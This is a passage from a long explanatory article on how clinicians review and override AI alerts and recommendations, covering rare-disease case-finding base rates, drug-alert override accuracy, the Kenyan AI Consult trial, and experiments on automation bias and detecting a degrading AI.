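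Checking is much harder to justify when the disease is unfamiliar. If the reviewer needs 50 minutes on average to find an error, the threshold rises to 8.5%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the best plan is then to check for about eight minutes and find 15% of the errors. A missed error would have to do about ten times as much harm to bring the threshold back down to 0.85%. In medicine it may well do that much, but the patient bears most of the harm while the clinician spends the time checking, so a clinician who thinks mainly of the next appointment will check less than the patient would want.

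The reviewer also has to know the AI's error rate. Lijo tested this with one language model that checked financial briefs against company filings. The model let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate of 30%. When the stated rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was software with the costs written into its instructions, so the result only suggests how people might behave. But a clinician who goes by a system's average accuracy could be misled in the same way.

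People may also respond more slowly to a change in the error rate. Strigini and colleagues expected that readers might grow less attentive as the software improved, but pointed out that fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer and the software misses few of those cancers. A reader may see too few misses to notice that they have become rarer.

A reviewer has to check many of an AI's drafts before deciding that it no longer needs checking. In Lijo's example, the reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error, all for the same kind of task, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the threshold. For most rare diseases, no single clinic will ever see that many patients.

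## Why are alerts for rare diseases so hard to judge?

Most alerts for rare diseases are false, even when the software is good, because so few of the people whose records it searches have the disease. A typical system, MendelScan from the British company Mendelian, searches the coded entries in general practice records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, for patterns that suggest a particular rare disease. It makes no diagnosis itself, and a clinician has to review each patient it flags.

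The company tested 42 of its own algorithms, covering 34 diseases, on the records of 39,655 patients with one of the diseases and two million randomly chosen controls (Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*). The median specificity was 99.9966%, or about 34 false flags for every million people without the disease, but the median sensitivity was only 3.8%. The company accepts that the algorithms miss most patients, because coded records often lack the relevant symptoms and looser criteria would flag more people than clinicians could review.

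The positive likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity to show how many times more likely a flag is in someone with the disease than in someone without it. The median ratio was 1,167. Few findings in ordinary medicine are that strong, yet only about 3% of flagged patients would have the disease.

### From a likelihood ratio of 1,167 to a 3% chance

The odds that a flagged person has the disease are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If a disease affects one person in 40,000, the odds before the flag are 1 to 39,999. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 1,167 gives odds of about 0.029 to 1, or a probability of 2.8%. The same calculation can be done with counts by applying the median sensitivity and specificity to a population of 40 million.

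| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |
| Do not have it | 1,360 | 39,997,640 | 39,999,000 |

Here, 38 of 1,398 flags (2.7%) are correct. The small difference arises because the median likelihood ratio doesn't exactly equal the ratio calculated from the other two medians.

A reviewer who dismissed all 1,398 flags unread would be right 97% of the time and would score higher on accuracy than the software, but all 38 patients the software had found would go undiagnosed. Override accuracy is therefore close to useless for rare-disease alerts unless it is reported with the number of true cases the reviewer dismissed.

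A patient without a flag is almost as likely to have the disease as before the search, because the median negative likelihood ratio was 0.96.

### When a 3% chance is worth pursuing

Weighing errors by harm also gives a threshold for investigating a flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged patient has the disease, C the cost of an unnecessary work-up, and M the cost of missing a case, over and above the work-up that the patient would have needed anyway. Both costs include harm to the patient. Dismissing the flag costs pM on average and investigating it costs (1 − p)C, so investigation is the better choice when

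p > C / (C + M)

If missing a case is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary work-up, a flag is worth pursuing when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 1/51, or just under 2%. A flag with a 2.8% chance is then worth pursuing, although it will probably prove false. At least half of MendelScan's algorithms clear this threshold. If missing a case were only 20 times as bad, the threshold would be 4.8% and the clinician would do better to dismiss the 2.8% flag.

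The ratio of 50 is an assumption, but medicine accepts similar odds elsewhere. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues cite a British National Health Service standard that symptoms justify a fast-track cancer referral if at least 3% of patients with them have cancer. That threshold implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral. For a rare disease, the right ratio depends on whether treatment exists, how harmful a delay is and how unpleasant the tests are.

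The probability can be as uncertain as the costs. For Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder in which fatty substances build up in the organs, the positive predictive value was 2.2% based on published estimates of how common the disease is, but 0.5% based on diagnoses in the records. With a threshold of 2%, only the higher figure favours investigation. The lower figure is probably too low, because records leave out undiagnosed patients, but a family doctor looking at one flag can't work out the true value.

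The decision is easier if the work-up can proceed in steps, because each step only has to be worth its own cost. *Clinical Validation of a Primary Antibody Deficiency Screening Algorithm for Primary Care* (Messelink, Welsing and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of 61,172 records in the Netherlands for signs of immune disorders in which the body doesn't make enough effective antibodies. Of the 400 patients whose records the researchers selected for closer reading, about one in 40 proved to have such a disorder. The proportion was about one in ten among the 104 who went on to a blood test, and ten out of 16 among those whose doctors then referred them to a specialist. The researchers estimated that a refined version of the scheme would cost about €5,260 per patient found, compared with €9,300 for Dutch breast cancer screening.

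### Why clinicians can't learn from these alerts

Clinicians might learn which rare disease alerts to trust if they saw many of them and soon heard how each one turned out. In general practice, neither happens. *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool* (Buendia, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot of MendelScan in one area of England. The software ran 76 algorithms on 68,705 records and flagged 227 patients. Doctors at the company that makes MendelScan rejected two-thirds of the flags before any family doctor saw them. That left 75, or about two for a doctor with 2,000 patients.

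If each flag had a 2.8% chance of being right, a doctor would need about 35 flags to expect one true case, and about 105 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. The company's filtering should improve those odds somewhat, but not enough for a doctor to learn much from two flags. The two would probably also be for different diseases. The median algorithm in the later validation flagged 3.7 people per 100,000, so one search of this doctor's records for any given disease would have about a one in fourteen chance of producing a flag.

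Feedback also comes late, taking between one and eight months in the pilot, depending partly on the test. A blood test quickly ruled out alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited condition that damages the lungs and liver, whereas a suspected chromosome disorder meant a referral to a geneticist. According to *General Practice Care for Patients with Rare Diseases in Belgium*, about a quarter of patients (23 of 94) waited at least a year between the first suspicion of their disease and its confirmation.

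The little feedback doctors get encourages them to dismiss these alerts. When they investigate, the results are mostly normal, so they may conclude that the software is poor. If they ignore an alert, they usually hear nothing unless someone else makes the diagnosis years later.

### The low-prevalence effect

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even when they are looking straight at it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

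Experts also miss more targets in their own field when those targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during the hospital screening.

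The two settings had different numbers of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists would presumably take more care over patients they believed to be real.

An observer may miss a target because it is hard to tell from its surroundings, or because the observer wants more evidence before reporting it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these causes. When targets were rare, observers demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from their surroundings did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be inflated.

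Demanding more evidence for a rare disease makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but not if missing the disease does far more harm than a false alarm.

In most of the low-prevalence conditions in these experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, close to the share of MendelScan's flags that are correct. A clinician working through a list of flags may therefore grow reluctant to believe any of them. But reading a patient's record differs from searching an image, and the experiments don't show how large the effect would be.

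Telling reviewers promptly how each flag turned out could make them more likely to dismiss the next one. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "absent" in experiments that told them after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

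### What clinicians have done with rare-disease flags

There is very little field evidence on alerts for rare diseases. The few trials that tracked them in practice are small, and Covid-19 disrupted several. Even research on opinions is scarce. In *Patients' and Providers' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and Electronic Health Record Use*, Martin, Grauman and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to December 2023 for studies of how patients and clinicians regard AI that screens records for rare diseases, and found none that qualified.

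General practices in the English pilot received 36 reports and replied to 28. At all but one of the practices, a research nurse looked at the reports first. The practices considered nine of the suggested diagnoses reasonable and rejected 16, ten because another condition explained the findings and six because someone had already ruled the disease out. The other three fell outside these categories, for instance because the patient had left the practice. Tests ruled out the disease in four of the nine plausible cases, two patients were waiting for a cardiologist's letter, and the researchers never learned the outcome of the remaining three. Four negative results are too few to judge the software, because if each patient had a 2.8% chance of having the disease, all four would test negative about 89% of the time.

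*Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease* (Hersh, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) had the same difficulty in Oregon. It used a model to look for acute hepatic porphyria, a metabolic disease that causes attacks of severe abdominal pain. The researchers picked out 22 patients with typical, unexplained symptoms and reached a clinician for 16. Clinicians refused testing in three cases because they thought it inappropriate. Seven patients took the urine test, which costs about $70, and none had porphyria. The researchers had estimated the model's precision at 6%, or 400 times better than chance. Even if that estimate was right, seven tests would all come back negative about 65% of the time.

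Rivière, Carot-Sans and colleagues added an alert for inherited immune disorders to the records that family doctors in Barcelona use (*Development of an Expert-Based Scoring System for Early Identification of Patients*, 2024). The alert flagged 299 of 19,391 people, and the doctors referred 43. The doctors could also order blood tests first or dismiss the alert, so not all of the other 256 were overrides. The pandemic ended the follow-up before anyone could report how many of the 299 had a disorder.

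The Dutch study is the clearest example of clinicians declining advice. After a search, a reading of patients' records and a blood test, the researchers advised referral for 32 patients. The doctors referred 16, of whom ten had an antibody disorder. They did not refer the other 16, and the researchers judged the reason invalid in ten of those cases, including one where the doctor said referral was too much effort. At least ten of the 32 patients had a disorder, so a low chance of disease can't explain the decisions not to refer. Nobody knows whether those decisions were right, because patients who aren't referred don't get the tests that would show it.

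Specialists can find undiagnosed patients by searching for them. In *Proactive identification of rare diseases* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues searched a Beijing hospital's records for signs of hereditary angioedema, which causes repeated swelling and can close the throat. Specialists read the records of the roughly 2,400 patients the search found, telephoned 111 of them and confirmed three new cases. One was a 64-year-old woman who had suffered attacks of abdominal pain since she was ten and whose appendix had been removed during those years. Her record already included a blood test from a hospital stay six years earlier, with a very low result that pointed to the disease. The three cases were 2.7% of the patients telephoned, about the same rate as for a typical MendelScan flag, but these callers knew the disease and were looking for it.

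### Patients already under investigation

All these flags came from searching records, mostly those of people whom no one suspected of having the disease. A suggestion about a patient whom doctors are already investigating is much more likely to be right, because such patients have the disease far more often. About one person in 100,000 has diagnosed acute hepatic porphyria with symptoms. *Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records data* reports 72 patients with confirmed porphyria and 347 who tested negative at two University of California centres, so 17% had the disease. Such centres attract unusual cases, so the share would be lower elsewhere, but still far higher than one in 100,000.

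Busch's ECG result deserved attention because Busch's symptoms already made amyloidosis more likely. The algorithm's sensitivity and specificity give it a likelihood ratio of only about nine. For someone picked at random, a positive result would raise the chance of amyloidosis from one in 40,000 to about one in 4,500. But if one in ten patients with symptoms like Busch's had amyloidosis, the same result would raise the chance to 50%.

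Reviewers can't simply apply a likelihood ratio from population screening to patients under investigation. MendelScan's controls were a random sample, and most would have looked nothing like a patient with a rare disease. People under investigation have many of the same symptoms whether or not they have the disease. Messelink and colleagues measured the difference using the probability that an algorithm ranks a patient with the disease above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Their original algorithm scored an estimated 0.99 across the whole population but 0.58 among the high-risk patients they had tested.

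The form of a suggestion can also hide the disease's base rate. Ada DX, a research prototype from Ada Health, gives doctors two lists of possible diseases. The "probability" list is ranked partly by how common each disease is, and the "fit" list only by how well each disease matches the findings. In *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) entered the records of 93 patients with confirmed rare diseases into the system, visit by visit. In 50 cases, the correct disease was in the top five of the fit list before the doctors had diagnosed it. The developers added missing diseases and findings to the system during the study, which probably improved this result.

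The researchers used the fit list for early visits because they did not expect a rare disease to be the most probable explanation until specific tests pointed to it. A disease can therefore rank first for fit and still be unlikely. The list can help a doctor decide what to rule out next, but the doctor still needs to know how common each disease is among patients with those findings.

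## How often are clinicians right when they override an alert?

Rare-disease alerts are too few, and their outcomes take too long to appear, to show whether clinicians are right to override them. The record for drug alerts is much fuller because hospitals have used them for decades, the software logs each one, and reviewers can check the patient's chart to judge whether the prescriber was right to override it. Most of these alerts apply fixed rules, such as a maximum dose or a list of drugs that interact badly.

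*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of them, and reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Some of this spread comes from the type of alert. At least 63% of overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate, and prescribers often explained that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. For drug interaction warnings, the figure ranged from 0% to 95%.

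Results also vary widely within a single type of alert. In two studies of kidney-related alerts in intensive care, 87.5% of overrides were appropriate in one and 27% in the other. Differences in the alerts and in the reviewers' criteria probably explain this gap better than differences in the doctors' judgement.

### Override accuracy depends on the alerts

At 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals, software checked prescriptions for patients whose kidneys clear drugs too slowly. Its alerts adjusted the suggested dose and, for some drugs, offered a substitute. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports 4,120 of these alerts over three years, of which prescribers overrode 3,221 (78.2%). Reviewers examined the charts behind 289 overrides, looking at the trend in kidney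 function over six months, the doctor's notes and any earlier attempt to use another drug. They judged 85 of these overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

The reasons prescribers gave were a poor guide to whether an override was appropriate. The most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers judged only 58 of the 180 overrides explained this way appropriate. Overrides were least often appropriate for new prescriptions (under 5%, compared with 36% for renewals). The prescribers who overrode most often were right almost as often as the others (28.4% compared with 31.6%). All the charts came from 35 prescribers who had each received more than 20 alerts, and other prescribers may have behaved differently.

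In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. They found that only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient, because the rules did not account for the individual's condition. Physicians overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, and reviewers agreed with 340 of those overrides, an accuracy of 95.8%, more than three times the Boston figure.

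That doesn't mean the physicians in Seoul were better judges. If clinicians overrode alerts at random, their override accuracy would equal the share of alerts that were not worth following, which in Seoul was 92.7%. The Boston hospitals had switched off their alerts for mild kidney impairment to spare prescribers the less important ones, so overriding one of the remaining alerts was less likely to be right.

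Even when most of their overrides are correct, clinicians can also dismiss a large share of the relevant alerts. The Seoul physicians overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, so more than half of them had no effect.

The 7.3% probably understates the quality of the Seoul system as a whole. Park and colleagues deliberately sampled from 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, and they left out drug interactions. Their study also shows that a log can be misleading. It recorded 182 of the sampled alerts as followed, but in at least 155 of those cases the physician prescribed the same drug unchanged within 48 hours.

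### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive too many irrelevant alerts tend to start ignoring all of them, including the important ones. This is called alert fatigue, and it is the opposite of automation bias, in which clinicians accept bad advice. In the Seoul sample, only about seven alerts in 100 were worth acting on, and at that rate clinicians can easily get into the habit of ignoring them all.

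Park and colleagues think that habit may explain why physicians overrode so many relevant alerts. The physicians still distinguished between alerts to some extent, overriding 96% of the irrelevant ones but 54% of the relevant ones. The Seoul system displayed alerts as a line of text beside the order and required no response, so some of the overrides may have been alerts that physicians never read.

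The obvious remedy is to raise fewer alerts, but then some errors will be missed. Penda Health faced this tradeoff when it set the thresholds for AI Consult's green, yellow and red signals. In early tests, Korom and colleagues found that gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, and that acknowledging one red alert could set off another. Penda stopped the repeat alerts and made gaps in the history less likely to trigger a red alert, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue.

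### Red alerts in the Kenyan trial

The randomised trial of AI Consult provides the most detailed record of how clinicians respond to a language model's alerts. It involved 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Even so, six family physicians who reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts rated it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 alerts, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

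The panel also judged whether each clinician's response was justified. The table below gives the counts from the trial report by Agweyu and colleagues, without the column for neutral advice.

| Clinician's response | Red alerts | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 9 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 532 | 16 | 86 (15%) |
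| Did not follow | 232 | 206 | 17 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 | 42 | 284 (28%) |

When clinicians rejected the advice outright, the panel sided with them in 18 of 232 cases (7.8%). Counting partial responses as overrides would raise this to 12.9%. The overall figure of 28.4% includes clinicians who took the advice, so it doesn't measure override accuracy.

Clinicians could somewhat distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. But safe advice was 22 times as common, so they rejected about 12 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. For the same reason, a reviewer's mistaken overrides do more harm as an AI improves.

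Of the 716 decisions that the panel faulted, 487 were partial responses. A clinician might have changed a drug as advised but not ordered the recommended test, perhaps because the patient could not pay for it. The published counts don't show which parts of the advice clinicians left out or why, so it is hard to know how serious these lapses were.

The panel seems to have considered mainly whether the advice was good, giving little weight to any reasons the clinician had for declining it. It judged 180 full acceptances justified, exactly the number of full acceptances of safe advice, and 18 rejections justified, almost the number of rejections of unsafe advice. The report doesn't link the two ratings case by case, so this is an inference from the totals.

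Clinicians should not have followed all of the tool's advice, even though their override accuracy was low. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's use of the tool in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, although the advice on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99%. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 encounters, the clinician's revisions completely removed a risk to the patient that was in the first notes.

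### Alerts that nobody acted on

Penda's study from early 2025 shows that some overrides were not really decisions. It tracked how many visits ended with a red signal. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference.

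Penda then made the alerts faster and more reliable, chose respected clinicians at each site to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The early overrides were probably not all deliberate disagreements with the alerts, since coaching and better software halved the rate.

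Clinicians who know their managers are counting red signals may also learn to write notes that don't trigger them. But better care seems to explain part of the change. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool found 6% fewer diagnostic errors among its users in the first month, which could be due to chance. After the coaching began, they found 16% fewer. These physicians were judging the notes, so better note-keeping could explain some of the gain.

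The study also reviewed 12 reports of harm or near misses. In three cases where clinicians had the tool, following its advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. In one, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The software had raised several red alerts, including a recommendation to give oxygen, but red alerts did not always appear on the screen that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these.

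In the other group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after the software generated red alerts but was set not to show them. These cases are the strongest argument for taking red alerts seriously, but such reports start from patients who came to harm, so they leave out those who did well after a clinician ignored an alert.

### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The trial gives little sign that patients suffered when clinicians rejected AI Consult's advice or benefited when they followed it, though one might expect both if nine in ten rejections were mistakes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower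 to 8% higher.

A modest benefit is still possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for software that only gives advice. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

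The null result doesn't show whether the overrides were right, because the trial compared clinicians with and without the tool, not patients whose clinicians followed an alert with patients whose clinicians ignored one. Clinicians could have overridden good advice often enough to erase a benefit the tool would otherwise have had. Many of the faulted decisions could also have been harmless, since most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. And two weeks is too short to see the effects of, say, untreated high blood pressure.

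In 2,000 encounters that the panel reviewed for quality, clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents that the model cost to run.

### Judges who override risk scores

In the courts, researchers can judge overrides by what happened afterwards. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The 10% who outperformed it seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

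Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so even this method relies on estimates of those outcomes. Medicine has the same problem with patients whose doctors dismiss an alert and never order the test.

Even if clinicians' average accuracy is low, a similar minority could still make useful overrides. The Kenyan trial can't show whether such a minority exists, because its 232 rejected alerts amount to only four or five for each clinical officer with the tool.

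### Panel judgement as a reference standard

The studies of drug alerts and the Kenyan reviews all rely on experts who read the record afterwards, and such experts often disagree. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In Seoul, kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded appropriately. In Penda's 2025 study, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29 for whether a visit contained an error, based on pairs of physicians who rated the same visit.

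The Boston reviewers reached 0.93, but they had first revised their criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of a sample of 50 overrides. This made their verdicts consistent, which is useful for comparing prescribers, but it doesn't show that the criteria were right. Few studies check such verdicts against patient outcomes. Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues examined whether inappropriate overrides led to harm, and all five reported that harm increased.

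The question reviewers answer also matters. The trial's panel saw the AI's advice and judged whether the clinician's response to it was justified. In the 2025 study, the raters did not see the advice and looked for errors in the clinician's work. They found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% where it was left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%.

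Red signals therefore did identify worse care, but these raters found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red and about a third of the treatments. That is far more favourable to the clinicians than the 8% from the trial's panel. The results aren't directly comparable, partly because the 2025 study included alerts that clinicians never saw, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a panel finds more fault when it starts from the AI's recommendation. A clinician who declines safe and appropriate advice hasn't always made an error, because the advice may not have been necessary.

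For tests and scans, the signal had no detectable relation to quality. Raters found errors in 29% of visits where the signal was left red and 31% of those where it was left green.

A panel also can't examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, measured how much this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, drafted a plan and revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the patient, decided on the actual treatment and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

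The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and almost no improvement in the revised ones. For 59 patients, academic doctors rated the plans from the written records alone and found that the share with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had met those 59 patients found a drop of less than four points, which could have been chance. The researchers had picked these patients because the physicians' ratings showed serious harm or a large change, so the gap may differ in size for ordinary visits.

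The health workers' overrides look much better than those in Nairobi when judged against the physician's own plan. The health workers followed 34% of the model's recommendations. Of those they ignored, about half would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, about 35% would have taken it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. If the physician was right, between 35% and 50% of the overrides were therefore correct. The health workers still did little to separate good recommendations from bad, because those they followed were only slightly better than the model's recommendations as a whole. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to classify the recommendations, which adds some uncertainty.

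Laboratory tests provided a check independent of anyone's opinion of the plan. After reading the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive, and 15 for urinary infections, one of which was also positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Health workers could therefore have ignored much of the advice to test for anaemia without missing a case. But the physicians were also an imperfect standard, since they failed to order a test for most patients who had anaemia.

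Much of the disagreement between the academic doctors and the physicians concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic doctors expected this to prevent more harm than the physicians expected. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors' longer training may have made them better judges of future risk. Alternatively, the physicians may have learned from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work.

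## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Expert panels often disagree about which overrides were right. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving clinicians cases with known answers, making some of the AI's advice wrong, and counting how often the clinicians follow the wrong advice. People who rely on human review assume that clinicians will mostly reject such advice, but AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

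### Wrong suggestions from a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues ran one such trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary references and, optionally, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians, but for the other half the researchers inserted serious mistakes into three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

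Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the other three. On that assumption, physicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

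Some of the 29 points may reflect the loss of good advice, because the comparison group had correct answers to consult and nobody worked without AI. An older study of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomised 457 clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time alone, 75.9% with a standard model, and 61.7% with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

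That software is long out of date, but the study shows that bad advice can hurt accuracy more than good advice helps it. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, while the standard model raised it by about three. At those rates, AI assistance would raise average accuracy only if clinicians got the biased model's advice in less than about a fifth of cases.

Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes an AI makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an experiment that used the model's own wrong suggestions. Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 29 of 51 cases (56.9%) when they saw its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when they did not. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, doctors would have made most of the matching mistakes without seeing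 the suggestion. Counting every accepted AI mistake as automation bias therefore overestimates that bias.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

A reviewer may also have to notice when a working system begins to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests, but set it to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. As an extra warning sign, each of the last ten sounds came with a picture of a different recording.

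Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers, they must have accepted the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time in the last block. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

In the first block, the participants trusted the AI too little. It was right 90% of the time, but with its help they were right only 81.5% of the time, so they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

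Half of the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, a step meant to keep them thinking independently. In the last block they got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for the others. Their first answers had not become less accurate as the AI declined, so they had abandoned correct answers they had already recorded. Their confidence in those first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

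The mismatched pictures don't seem to have made the sounds harder to judge, because the same participants saw them before giving their first answers. The pictures may still have changed how people responded to the AI. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience had no detectable effect on the results, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out an effect.

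Participants did not learn which answers were right, so their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a listener working alone is right 75% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. The listener would disagree with the AI on about three recordings in ten when it is 90% accurate, four or five when it is 60% accurate, and seven or eight when it is always wrong. The early decline would be easy to miss in so few recordings, but the final collapse should be obvious.

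A listener who could only guess would disagree with the AI half the time, whether it was always right or always wrong. Clinicians who review diagnoses of diseases they have never seen are closer to this position. However attentive they are, they can learn little from their disagreements with the AI about whether it still works.

### Sixty patients with immediate results

Clinicians might do better if they found out what happened to each patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), which reports two experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians, recruited through an online survey platform. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give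 the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | True effectiveness | Label | Share treated | Average rating |
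|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50 | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 |
| Experiment 1 | 50 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2 | 0 | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 |
| Experiment 2 | 0 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 |

The physicians' trust in the labels limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. But in the second, they left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and these patients recovered as often as the treated ones, so the physicians had enough evidence to see that the drug was useless.

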